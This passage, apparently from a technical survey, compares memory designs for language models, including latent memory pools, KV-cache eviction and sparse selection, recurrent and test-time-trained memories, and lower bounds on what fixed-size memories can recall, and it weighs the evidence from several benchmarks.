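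Yan and colleagues sorted the memories of MemoryLLM and M+ by attention at layer 13, which raised accuracy by only about two points on average. They didn't filter these memories, because both models expect a memory of fixed length. Filtering produced most of the gain in the simple memory, so the most informative experiment on M+ would be to filter its memory, which hasn't been done.

MemDefrag's advantage also nearly disappears on LongBench, where its share of answers containing the correct string was within about one point of M+'s on five of the six datasets. Three of the six require combining facts from several documents, so keeping only two passages could easily discard a necessary fact.

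### The conflict with the M+ paper

Fifty updates come to about 25,000 tokens. In the M+ paper, the model retained facts for more than 160,000 tokens. The two results are hard to reconcile on NaturalQA, where M+ was close to the floor in the rerun at less than a sixth of that distance. They conflict less on SQuAD, because M+ was still almost 13 points above the floor after 50 updates, and Wang and colleagues set no minimum accuracy for their claim that M+ still recalls facts at 160,000 tokens.

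The two tests differ in several ways:

| | M+ paper | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per dataset | 100 | 500 |
| Selection | Questions that gpt-4o-mini could answer | Questions filtered to limit prior knowledge and overlap between passages |
| Unrelated passages | From SQuAD in both tests | Apparently from the same dataset as the target |
| Order | Target first | Shuffled after every update |
| Scoring | Follows MemoryLLM, which allowed 10 tokens | Answer string anywhere in 32 tokens |
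| Longest distance | About 160,000 tokens | About 25,000 tokens |

The scoring can't explain the rerun's lower results, since a longer response has more chances to include the answer. The choice of questions might explain them. If the M+ paper's questions covered facts the model already knew, accuracy would level off well above zero, which would look like retention. But SnapKV, which also ran on Llama-3.1-8B, did poorly on the same questions beyond 30,000 tokens, so prior knowledge is unlikely to account for all of M+'s lead.

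The unrelated passages could explain why the gap is largest on NaturalQA. In the rerun, the target no longer stood out as the only NaturalQA passage in memory.

Shuffling may also have hurt M+. If the rerun shuffled M+'s own pool, the memory tokens that M+ attends to while writing a chunk would often come from somewhere other than the previous chunk, which rarely happened in training. That would make the test unfair to M+, although it would remove an artificial regularity from the comparison.

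The LongBench scores are another reason for caution. M+ scored 38.56 on HotpotQA in its own paper but only 8.56 in the rerun, which reports F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. MemDefrag scored 8.88 in the rerun, so the low numbers don't indicate a fault specific to M+. Long answers lower F1, and the rerun probably allowed or encouraged them. Whatever the cause, absolute scores from the two papers aren't comparable. The public version of M+ may also differ from the one in the paper, since its model card names an older base model.

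Neither paper establishes how far back M+ can remember. The M+ result is based on few questions, and the rerun, by the developers of a competing method, stops at 25,000 tokens. A test of the public model on the 500 questions, out to 160,000 tokens, would resolve most of the disagreement if it left the passages in order and measured a floor for M+ itself.

### Bringing back whole documents

Bennett and colleagues provide some independent evidence that this kind of memory can work over long distances. Their generalized neural memory is a version of MemoryLLM that receives an instruction with each document, such as to remember only the user's food preferences. They found that with MemoryLLM's fixed pool alone, retention decayed exponentially over about 20 documents. For longer sequences, they used their own version of M+'s store, which retrieves whole documents without a trained retriever.

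In one test, the model read 400 short conversations in which simulated users described their tastes and habits. It then answered multiple-choice questions with four options. The score combines accuracy $A$ on the preferences the model should have learned with the rate $L$ at which it wrongly used preferences it should have ignored:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2A\,(100 - L)}{A + (100 - L)}$$

In runs of ten conversations, the model scored 93.8 on the most recent one. In the long runs, it still scored 73.2 on conversations 300 places back. Since $L$ can't be negative, $A$ must have been at least 58% at that distance. The test also excluded questions that the model would have answered correctly with an empty memory, so a model that had forgotten everything and gave its usual answers would have had an accuracy of zero.

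Bennett and colleagues estimate that about 40 of these conversations fit in 7,400 tokens, so 300 conversations would take up roughly 55,000 tokens. That is more than twice the distance at which M+ came close to the floor in the rerun. Bennett and colleagues' system scored higher than the others they tested at every distance they plotted. One of the other systems kept the conversations in its prompt as text, but had room for only the latest 40 or so.

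The task was easier than the retention test in some respects. A conversation of about 185 tokens yields 256 vectors per layer, so writing it involves no real compression, and the model had trained on similar conversations. Training also improved how the model writes to memory, not just how it retrieves from it. When Bennett and colleagues trained the model only to read from memory, its scores in shorter tests fell most of the way back to those of the original MemoryLLM.

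Even so, both their system and MemDefrag select a whole passage and give the model that passage's surviving vectors in every layer. M+ retrieves only scattered fragments, about 30% of the target's stored tokens in Wang and colleagues' measurements. This could plausibly account for much of M+'s loss, but testing it would require replacing M+'s retriever with one that returns whole passages and leaving everything else unchanged.

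## What a memory of fixed size can recall

MemoryLLM and M+ lose facts because of how they delete, search and read their vectors, and a better design might avoid much of this loss. But any memory that stops growing can hold only a limited number of independent facts, whatever its design, because it has a fixed number of bits.

### Why exact recall needs a large memory

Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove that no method can shrink the key-value cache very far if attention must still work for every possible set of keys and values. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a table of bits with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Bob needs one of the bits, but Alice doesn't know which. She can pass him the table through the memory of an attention head:

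1. Alice and Bob agree in advance on $n$ keys of $d$ numbers each, all nearly perpendicular to one another.
2. Alice feeds $n$ tokens to the head. Token $i$ has the $i$-th key, and its value is the $i$-th row of her table.
3. She sends Bob the head's memory, in whatever compressed form the method stores it, and nothing else.
4. Bob wants the bit in row $i$ and column $j$. He gives the head a long query that points in the direction of key $i$, $q = C\,k_i$.
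5. The softmax puts almost all the weight on token $i$, so the output is almost exactly row $i$, and Bob reads its $j$-th number.

In the proof, $C$ is about $2.5 \ln n$, which leaves only about $1/n$ of the weight for all the other tokens together.

Bob could have asked for any bit, so the memory must contain most of the table. If he gets the right bit nine times out of ten, a standard argument from information theory gives a minimum size for the memory:

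$$S \ge nd\,\bigl(1 - h(0.1)\bigr) \approx 0.53\,nd \text{ bits}$$

Here $h(0.1) \approx 0.47$ is the uncertainty, in bits, left in a yes-or-no answer that is wrong one time in ten. The proof also needs $d$ to be at least some constant multiple of $\log n$, because otherwise $n$ keys could not all be nearly perpendicular. Llama-3.1-8B's keys have 128 numbers each, which is enough for its full context.

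For one key-value head with 131,072 tokens, the minimum is about 1.1 MiB, while the head's full cache takes 64 MiB. This proof therefore doesn't rule out compressing the cache by a factor of 60. The minimum is low because Bob already knows the keys and each number in a value carries only one bit. SnapKV's budget of 1,024 tokens takes 0.5 MiB per head, which is below even this minimum.

Haris and Onak show that the memory must still grow in proportion to $nd$ even if every number in the output may be off by, say, 90%. This is true even when attention concentrates on a few tokens, as it usually does and as most eviction methods rely on. Each of Bob's queries needs only one token, but the head has to compress its memory before it receives the query. Eviction methods that choose which tokens to keep before the question arrives have the same problem.

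The proof is about the worst case. Alice's table is random, so no part of it can be predicted from the rest, and Bob might ask about any part. Ordinary prose is redundant, and people ask about some parts of a document far more than others. The keys and values in a real model aren't arbitrary either. If the same minimum applied to all 256 key-value heads of Llama-3.1-8B, they would need about 270 MiB, yet the model computes their contents from half a megabyte of text. Haris and Onak leave open whether much smaller memories could work for typical inputs.

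### Counting facts

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, applies a similar argument to any model that reads a text token by token and then answers from what it has stored. Zhou proves that no such model can have all three of these desirable properties: work per token that does not increase with the length of the text, memory that does not increase with the length, and a number of recallable facts that increases in proportion to the length.

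The facts in the proof are pairs of a key and a value, with each value drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. A memory of $q$ bits can carry at most $q$ bits of information about the values. To recall one value with an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the model needs at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ bits. The values are independent, so these requirements add up, and the number of facts the model can recall is at most

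$$n^* \le \frac{q}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

Zhou also assumes that the model can't look ahead and that its memory is numerically stable, which prevents it from storing unlimited information in the digits of a single number.

The "triangle" is a conflict between two properties, fixed-size memory and proportional recall. The proof never uses the work per token, so the conflict remains however much computation the model does. Zhou's example of a model with a small memory and full recall keeps the original text on disk and rereads it for each question, but Zhou doesn't count that text as memory. The definitions also mistakenly limit a text to $V$ pairs, however long it is, because each key must be a different token from the vocabulary. Keys of several tokens would fix this, and the counting argument would still hold.

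The limit is too high to explain the failures of current systems. MemoryLLM's pool contains about 16 billion bits. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an error rate of 10%, the formula allows about 1.3 billion one-token facts. In practice, MemoryLLM recalls little of a passage once it has read a few dozen more.

Zhou's experiments can't test the limit for the same reason. They used models with two to four layers, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and texts of at most 64 tokens, which have room for only 20 pairs. The models with a fixed memory had 65,536 bits, enough for more than 18,000 pairs according to the formula. The comparison between architectures is more informative. On 64-token texts, a small Transformer with its full cache recalled 16 pairs, while the best model with a fixed memory recalled four.

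### The price of not knowing the question

A memory doesn't need to be ready for every question if only a few are likely. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, describe memory compression as a rate–distortion problem, a type of problem from the theory of data compression. The aim is to choose a compressed memory $Z$ of the history $H$ that minimizes the average loss over the questions $Q$ and correct answers $Y$ that actually occur:

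$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{loss}(\text{answer from } Z \text{ and } Q,\; Y)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(Z) \le B$$

This applies to both eviction and latent memory, and it fits SnapKV's results on SCBench, which were far better for summaries and similar tasks than for random strings. SnapKV's attention scores and MemDefrag's self-information both roughly estimate how much the loss would rise if the model dropped a token.

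Colaco and Lahjouji derive a lower bound on the error rate from this:

$$P_{\text{error}} \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where $H(Y \mid Q)$ is the information in the answer to one question, in bits, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. The bound is correct but very weak. A random five-digit number contains about 17 bits, so the bound has no force for any memory larger than that.

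They also claim that compressing before the question is known takes exactly $H(Q)$ extra bits, where $H(Q)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the question. Alice and Bob's problem shows that the true number can be far higher. With 131,072 rows and 128 columns, Bob can specify the bit he wants in 24 bits. If Alice knew his choice, she could send him a single bit. Because she doesn't, she has to send almost nine million. The number of extra bits depends on how much independent information the possible questions cover, rather than on how many bits it takes to specify one of them.

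A small memory can therefore work well over a very long text if the questions concern only a little of the text and the model knows what kind of fact to look for.

### Passing memory from segment to segment

*Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) introduced a model of the same name, RMT, whose memory consists of a few vectors that it rewrites after each segment of text. For segment $s$, with text $X_s$ and memory tokens $M_s$, it computes

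$$[\,R_s,\; H_s,\; M_{s+1}\,] = \mathrm{Transformer}\bigl([\,M_s,\; X_s,\; M_s\,]\bigr)$$

The input contains two copies of the memory tokens, one before the text and one after it. The text can attend to the first copy. The second copy attends to both the old memory and the new text, and its outputs become the memory for the next segment. The model predicts words from $H_s$, the outputs for the text, and discards $R_s$, the outputs of the first copy.

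RMT passes one set of vectors from the top of the network back to the bottom and recomputes all of them each time, whereas MemoryLLM keeps a separate pool in each layer. RMT can copy a fact forward indefinitely, but only if it learns to do so.

The model learns this because errors in a later segment also adjust how it writes to memory in earlier ones. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey, notes that the original experiments traced errors back through up to four segments. Tracing errors back is much easier with a handful of vectors than with MemoryLLM's whole pool.

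### Simple facts scattered through books

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) tested RMT on much longer texts than the needle and retention tests use. The benchmark takes short stories from bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reasoning tasks, and scatters their sentences through the text of books. A typical sentence is "Mary traveled to the office", and a typical question is "Where is Mary?" The answer depends on the latest sentence about Mary, so a system that finds an earlier one will get it wrong. Harder tasks need two or three facts. To locate the milk, for example, a model may have to combine a sentence about Mary picking it up with a later one about where she went.

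The RMT tested was based on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters, and used 16 memory tokens and segments of 512 tokens. It was trained separately for each task on 10,000 examples, starting with texts of one segment and working up to 32, or about 16,000 tokens. It did almost as well at 128,000 tokens as at 16,000, and still had high accuracy on single-fact questions at 10 million. ARMT, a later version that adds an associative memory, worked with texts of up to 50 million tokens.

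The longest text RMT read had 11.1 million tokens, or about 21,700 segments. RMT rewrites its memory once per segment, so to have an 80% chance of retaining a fact from the beginning, its chance of losing the fact at each rewrite must be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

The results are less certain at the greatest lengths. At 10 million tokens, the test had only 100 examples, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of four percentage points. Three training runs of RMT also gave noticeably different results on texts longer than the training texts.

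The result is compatible with the lower bounds because the model has to remember so little. In bAbI's first task, four people move between six places. The model only needs to know where each person was last seen, or that the person hasn't appeared yet. That makes $7^4 = 2{,}401$ combinations, so 12 bits are enough however long the book is. RMT's 16 memory tokens have 768 numbers each, about 197,000 bits in total at two bytes per number. If the questions could be about any sentence in the book, the memory needed would grow with the text, and RMT would fail.

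RMT had also been trained on the same kind of question, so it had learned which information to pick out. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that bAbI's small vocabulary makes its sentences easy to recognize. Both factors make the test much easier than the retention test. Mamba, another model with a fixed-size memory, did better than RMT and ARMT on the task with three supporting facts, in which a story can contain up to 320 sentences.

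Systems that searched the book for relevant sentences got about 60% of single-fact questions right, regardless of length. They did worse than random guessing when the answer needed two or three facts, which Kuratov and colleagues attribute partly to the search losing the order of events. General-purpose models of 2024 used only about 10% to 20% of their context effectively, but they had no training on these tasks. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples also made GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B much more accurate on long texts that fit within their context limits. Much of RMT's advantage may therefore come from training for the task.

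### A small network that learns while it reads

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model that stores earlier input in the weights of a small neural network, which it continues to train while it reads. The main model's weights stay fixed, so this differs from training facts into the model itself.

The small network $\mathcal{M}$ learns to return a token's value when given its key. For each token, the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and measures how wrong the network's answer is:

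$$\ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

It then updates the network's weights in two steps:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient "surprise", and it is large when the network's answer is far off and small when the network has already stored the association. The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries some of this surprise over to the next tokens, because the important words may come just after the surprising one. The factor $1 - \alpha_t$ shrinks all the old weights a little to make room. Titans computes $\alpha_t$ separately for each token, so the old weights can fade quickly or hardly at all. To read from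 the memory, the model runs a query through the network and takes the output, without changing the weights.

A simple case shows how such a memory fills up. Suppose $\mathcal{M}$ is a single matrix and the keys have length one, with no forgetting and nothing carried over. One step then changes the matrix to

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - 2\theta_t\,(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

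With $\theta_t = 1/2$, the matrix now returns exactly $v_t$ for the key $k_t$. Its output for another key $k'$ changes in proportion to the dot product $k_t^\top k'$, so the update interferes with similar keys but not perpendicular ones. A matrix with 64 columns has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular keys. Titans can instead use a network with two or more layers, which can store more complicated relationships.

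Behrouz and colleagues trained their models on texts of 4,000 tokens and tested them on single-needle tasks from RULER. These are the scores at 16,000 tokens on three versions of the task. All the models in the first four rows rely on fixed-size memories alone:

| Model | S-NIAH-PK | S-NIAH-N | S-NIAH-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
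| Titans, memory network only | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Titans, memory network with attention | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |

TTT also trains its memory by gradient steps but has neither the forgetting factor nor the carried-over surprise. In a separate ablation, Titans' long-context accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.6% without forgetting and to 87.1% without carried-over surprise. Replacing the deeper network with a single matrix lowered accuracy to 85.3%.

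The model in the last row divides the text into segments. It uses each segment to query the memory network, then places the results before the segment and applies ordinary attention to both. Attention handles recent text precisely and helps select what the network stores.

The table has no Transformer with a full cache, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by using a fixed memory. Each text contains only one needle, so the test measures how well a model ignores irrelevant text rather than how many facts it can hold.

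Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens, and that a small version fine-tuned on BABILong outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4. As with RMT, the comparison favors the model that was trained on the task. Zhou classes Titans as a fixed-memory model. The memory network in Titans has a fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits, so the same limit applies.

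Other researchers have found these results hard to check. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reimplements Titans because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. *ATLAS* (2025) changes the update rule so that the memory learns from a window of text rather than from the current token alone, because a single word may not be surprising even when the event it belongs to is worth remembering.

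### Thirty-two associations in 32 KiB

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, tested how well a small matrix memory holds many facts at once. The model is a variant of DeltaNet, whose update is the single-matrix rule above with $\beta_t$ in place of $2\theta_t$. It has 14 million parameters and two blocks, each with a 64-by-64 memory matrix. At four bytes per number, the two matrices take 32 KiB.

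Each test text links 32 randomly chosen tokens in a random cycle. Every token is a key, and its value is the next token in the cycle. Each pair takes seven tokens to state, for a total of 224, and a short question about one key's value follows. Each text has its own random tokens and cycle, so the model can't learn the answers in training.

After 20,000 training steps, the model answered 99.95% of the questions correctly, averaged over three training runs. The scoring covered only the 32 values in the text, so guessing would give 3.1%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model would produce the right token from its whole vocabulary. Accuracy was still 99.89% when Larson added filler between the pairs and the question, for a total of 1,798 tokens. The filler consisted of repeated tokens. New pairs would have made the test harder, because they would have competed for space in the matrix.

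Larson also erased one of the two matrices before asking the question. Accuracy fell to roughly chance or below without the first matrix but hardly changed without the second, so almost everything the model needed was in the first matrix, which takes up 16 KiB.

To help keep the model's associations apart, each key combines what the model has learned with a fixed random vector for that token. This probably makes the keys more nearly perpendicular, like the ones Alice and Bob agree on. The 32 KiB doesn't include the tables of random vectors, which take another 24.5 MiB. It's reasonable to leave them out when counting what the model remembers, because they contain nothing about the text.

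The result is far from any theoretical limit. Identifying one of 32 values takes five bits, so the answers to all 32 questions contain 160 bits, while the two matrices have 262,144. With 48 pairs, the model scored near chance, but Larson trained that version for only 5,000 steps, so it may have needed more training rather than more memory.

Larson also trained a Transformer of similar size on the same texts. Its cache takes 4 KiB per token, so 32 KiB would hold only eight tokens, and a full cache for the pairs and the question would take about 920 KiB, more than 20 times the size of the matrix. But the Transformer scored only 2.8% with its full cache, no better than guessing, so the comparison doesn't show that the matrix does the same job in less space. Larson tried 11 configurations, with up to 44.6 million parameters and 60,000 training steps, and none learned the task.

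This is unusual, because attention is normally good at recalling associations. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that a 70-million-parameter attention model recalled associations better than a 1.4-billion-parameter model that used gated convolutions, a substitute for attention that takes less compute. Zhou's two-layer Transformer also learned to recall 16 pairs. Larson's Transformer probably failed to learn because of something in the training setup, though Larson did not find the cause.

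The Transformer also scored near chance when Larson limited its cache. Since it couldn't answer even with its full cache, those scores don't show how much the deleted entries mattered. A fair comparison of memory sizes would need a Transformer that first learns the task with its full cache, so Larson draws no conclusion about memory efficiency.

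## Keeping everything and selecting when the question arrives

A memory that grows with the text is not subject to the limits on fixed-size memories. In Haris and Onak's example, Alice could give Bob her whole table, and Bob would look up only the row he needs. Both lines of research have moved towards this design, in which the system keeps a record of all the text, often in CPU memory or on disk, and the model reads a small part of it for each question. M+ largely works this way, with its long-term store and retriever, and so does MemDefrag, which ranks stored passages by attention.

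A memory system that selects entries when a question arrives doesn't have to predict which facts will be needed. If it fails to retrieve a ship's name for one question, the name is still stored for the next. But the search can miss relevant entries, and the store keeps growing. Most of these systems also compress the text as they store it, so they rarely keep everything exactly.

### Selection without deletion in the key-value cache

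Early systems of this kind, such as Quest and InfLLM (both 2024), work with existing models without further training. They divide the key-value cache into blocks, compare each query with a short summary of every block, and attend only to the best matches. Newer models learn during training what to select.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, added a learned selection step to one of its models through further training, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), three versions of GLM-5, another open-weight model, use the same mechanism. It gives attention a small search component, the indexer, which has its own queries and keys. *AttentionIndex* (2026) gives the score of an earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$ as

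$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\, \max\left(0,\; q_{t,j} \cdot k_s\right)$$

where $j$ runs over the indexer's heads and $w_{t,j}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to head $j$. The layer picks the $k$ tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention to those alone. Scoring is cheap because all the indexer's heads share one key per token and the arithmetic can use low precision.

The model repeats this selection for every token it generates, so an indexer that misses the ship's name for one word of the answer may still find it for the next, whereas SnapKV selects what to keep only once.

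*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines selection with compression. In some layers, the model creates one cache entry for every four tokens before the indexer searches. Each entry is a weighted average of vectors from eight neighboring tokens, so adjacent entries overlap. Unlike the mixing of old and new vectors that failed in MemoryLLM, this averaging combines only neighboring tokens, with weights that the model learns during its main training. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), the model then reads 512 or 1,024 entries for each query. A context of 1,048,576 tokens has 262,144 entries, so the model reads at most 0.4% of them, the equivalent of about 4,000 tokens.

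Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to every entry. This gives the model a rough view of the whole text, which may help when the indexer misses a passage. Both kinds of layer also attend to the most recent tokens without compression.

DeepSeek tested the larger V4 model with contexts of one million tokens. It scored 83.5 on MRCR, in which a model has to reproduce one of several very similar passages from a long conversation, and 62.0 on CorpusQA, a set of questions about large document collections. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 and 71.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3 and 53.8. These are good results for a model that reads so little of its cache at each step. But we can't use them to work out how much the selection reduces accuracy, because the three models differ in many other ways. The right control would be a version of V4 with full attention.

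High selection recall also doesn't show that the search found the entry with the answer. *AttentionIndex* defines recall as the share of the indexer's own top $k$ entries that a faster search also finds. By this definition, DeepSeek reports 99.7% recall after storing the scores at lower precision. The faster search therefore finds almost all the entries the original indexer selects, but both could miss the one with the answer.

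### Making the cache smaller and the search faster

Keeping every entry still takes a lot of memory. In the tests in *Multi-layer Indexer*, GPU memory limited a server to six requests at a time with contexts of 128,000 tokens, and two with 195,000. The indexer also has to score every key, which takes longer as the text grows, while the time needed to attend to the selected entries stays the same. At long contexts, the indexer takes up most of the time needed to generate each token.

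*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that addresses both problems. Groups of layers share one set of cache entries, stored at about four bits per number. Together with merging, this reduces the cache for distant text to 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 GB for a context of one million tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, needs 147 times as much per token. This cache stays in GPU memory while the model answers, and the software keeps a copy in CPU memory or on an SSD for later requests that start with the same text.

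The model also searches less because only one layer in the upper half of the network scores the whole text. That layer divides the entries into small blocks, gives each block the score of its highest-scoring entry, and puts the top blocks into a pool of candidates. The pool holds 2,048 blocks of eight entries, or 16,384 candidates. Later layers either choose their own 512 entries from this pool or reuse an earlier layer's choice.

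This makes the layers more dependent on one another. If the first search leaves an entry out of the pool, no later layer in the upper half can use it while the model processes that token. If each layer searched the whole text instead, a later one could find what an earlier one had missed. DeepSeek trains the model with the shared pool, which should help the first search select what the later layers need. The model outperforms its predecessor overall with a quarter of the cache, but it also has more parameters and better training data.

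*FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps only part of V4's compressed cache in GPU memory. An additional indexer predicts which entries the model will need and loads them. The original indexer then selects from those, so the model can read a fact only if both indexers select the entry that holds it.

Not all leading open-weight models select in this way. Nie and colleagues note that Kimi K3 instead combines ordinary attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory.

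### MemOnce: one search for all layers

Nie and colleagues presented MemOnce, the latent memory with a single search per question, in December 2026. They built it on Qwen3.5, whose four-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, eight of them with ordinary attention. It works as follows:

1. The system divides the text into chunks of 512 tokens and runs each through the model, with a small trained adapter switched on. It keeps the final-layer vectors of the last 64 tokens and discards the rest.
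2. From the last of these vectors, it computes a search key of 1,024 numbers for the chunk.
3. The latest 16 chunks, about 8,000 tokens of text, stay in GPU memory. Older chunks move to CPU memory or an SSD, but their search keys stay on the GPU.
4. When a question arrives, the system computes a key for it in the same way, loads the 64 older chunks with the most similar keys, and puts them back in chronological order.
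5. Small trained projections turn the loaded vectors into keys and values for each of the eight attention layers. The model then answers with its original weights.

Each chunk takes 320 KiB, or 640 bytes per token of text, and a million tokens take 640 MiB. The model can read vectors from 80 chunks at once, which cover about 41,000 tokens.

Nie and colleagues report that MemOnce reduces the memory cache on the GPU from 32 GB to 25 MB at one million tokens, a factor of 1,313. The 25 MB covers only the compressed vectors. The keys and values decoded from them would take another 160 MiB at the 32 KiB per token that Qwen3.5-4B's ordinary cache uses, which would make the reduction closer to 170-fold.

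MemOnce also trains its search more directly than M+, which learns to recognize vectors from the same document. MemOnce trains on a million conversations in which a larger model marked the turns containing the evidence for each answer. The training loss falls when the search ranks those turns above the others.

These are the accuracies on three of the five memory benchmarks Nie and colleagues used, with approximate text lengths. All the systems use Qwen3.5-4B except M+, which has eight billion parameters and an older base model.

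| System | LoCoMo, 21,000 tokens | LongMemEval, 115,000 tokens | PersonaMem, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 69.6 | 42.2 | 33.6 |
| Text search, best 8 dialogues | 45.1 | 52.4 | 45.2 |
| M+ | 46.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 |
| MemOnce, recent chunks only | 20.1 | 14.0 | 37.4 |
| MemOnce | 67.0 | 47.4 | 48.0 |

MemOnce averaged 60.1 across all five benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for the full-context model. Nie and colleagues suggest that leaving out irrelevant text helps the model attend to the relevant text, much as Li and colleagues suggested for SnapKV.

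The three benchmarks differ in how well they test selection. A LoCoMo conversation is short enough for MemOnce to load almost all of it, so its score there mostly reflects how well it compresses and reads. PersonaMem questions have four options, and MemOnce scored 37.4 without retrieving any older text, so retrieval added only about 11 points. LongMemEval is a better test because MemOnce can load only about a third of each history, and retrieval raised its score from 14.0 to 47.4. Searching the original text scored five points higher than MemOnce, which in turn scored five points higher than using the full context. With 500 questions, chance could account for some of each gap.

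Nie and colleagues also combined 9,848 passages from HotpotQA into a text of 1.35 million tokens and asked 500 questions, each of which required facts from several passages. They ran every system with and without its memory, and the score without memory serves as that system's floor. The last column uses the formula to calculate the share of facts a model recalled among those it didn't already know.

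| System | With memory | Floor | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 26.6% | 10.6% | 18% |
| M+ | 33.4% | 7.2% | 28% |
| Text search | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43% |
| MemOnce | 59.4% | 19.6% | 50% |

This is strong evidence that a latent memory can retrieve facts from a very long text. M+ was at a disadvantage, though, because its store would have kept only about the last 300,000 tokens. MemOnce's training was also somewhat relevant to the task, since it included questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

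Nie and colleagues report that keeping one vector in eight lowers accuracy by less than 0.3 points compared with keeping all of them. But they measured this on small models and mostly on common-sense questions with short prompts, which hardly require long-term memory. We can infer little from this comparison about whether 64 vectors preserve an exact date from a 512-token chunk.

### One vector per document

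*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) compresses much further. The system stores one vector for each document chunk, computed by the kind of embedding model that search engines use. When a question arrives, a trained module with 194 million parameters reads all the stored vectors and produces 16 memory tokens. An unmodified Qwen3-8B receives these in place of the documents.

Memorilla builds up its 16 memory tokens by attending to every stored vector, so a relevant chunk may get too little weight, but no cutoff excludes it completely. Compression is the more obvious risk, since one vector has to represent everything in a chunk before anyone has asked about it.

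On FactKG, where a model judges whether a claim is true, Memorilla scored 84.3% and Qwen3-8B with all the documents in its prompt scored 80.4%. However, Fallahpour and colleagues trained the memory module on examples from every benchmark in their main evaluation, while Qwen3-8B had no such training. Some of Memorilla's lead may therefore come from learning the tasks, as with RMT on BABILong.

Fallahpour and colleagues also compared Memorilla with a system that searches the original text and gives the model 50 chunks. They tested both on questions about stories and scored the answers by word overlap with the correct answer. Memorilla scored 7.0 points higher on "how" questions and 4.9 higher on "why" questions, while text search scored 3.5 points higher on "who" questions and 2.9 higher on "which" questions. The researchers acknowledge that Memorilla can lose fine details. They think the likely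 cause is that the embedding model was not trained to compress text for later recall.

### One vector per fact

*Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* (Ryu, Piao and Kim, 2026) stores individual sentences as vectors. A filter picks out sentences with names, numbers or identifiers, and the model assigns each one a label, usually a name. The system then writes a short prompt, such as "Recall the fact about Sandra", and adjusts a vector until adding it inside the model makes the model reproduce the sentence. This takes 40 optimization steps per sentence, and 20 more if the first attempt fails. Afterwards, the system discards the text.

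The system never changes the model's weights. To answer a question, it finds up to five matching labels, has the model regenerate up to 24 sentences, and puts these into an ordinary prompt as text.

This store doesn't keep everything, because the filter and a storage limit decide which sentences to save before any question arrives. It is included here because Ryu and colleagues recorded the stage at which each failure occurred, over tests with three small models:

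| Test | Correct | Search failed | Sentence reproduced badly | Model answered wrongly | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact in a book, 128,000 to 2 million tokens | 48 of 55 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two facts in a book, 128,000 to 1 million tokens or more | 11 of 32 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Wikipedia questions, 16,000 tokens | 11 of 24 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wikipedia questions, 128,000 to 2 million tokens | 15 of 23 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

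Of the 42 failures with a known cause, 22 came from the search and none from the filter. In another BABILong task, however, the filter removed necessary sentences that contained no name or number.

Ryu and colleagues emphasize that single-fact accuracy was still 50% to 80% at two million tokens. The models answered eight of 12 questions correctly at that length, with three to five questions per model, so the pooled results in the table are better evidence.

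The search depends heavily on how the question is worded. When the question shared few words with the stored fact, the system answered one of eight questions correctly, while ordinary text search answered seven.

It's also unclear what storing facts as vectors adds over storing them as text. For Llama-3.1-8B, each stored fact takes 18,432 numbers, or 36 KiB at two bytes each, and the model turns it back into a sentence before using it. Saving the sentence would take perhaps a hundred bytes and couldn't introduce copying errors. Ryu and colleagues compared their system with a search over larger pieces of the original text, but not with a search over the same selected sentences.

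### Vectors that contain a fact the model can't use

In *NextMem*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-8B to compress 128 tokens into 15 vectors and another to turn the vectors back into text. The reconstructed SQuAD passages had a word-overlap score of 0.89 out of 1, so a name or date could still be wrong.

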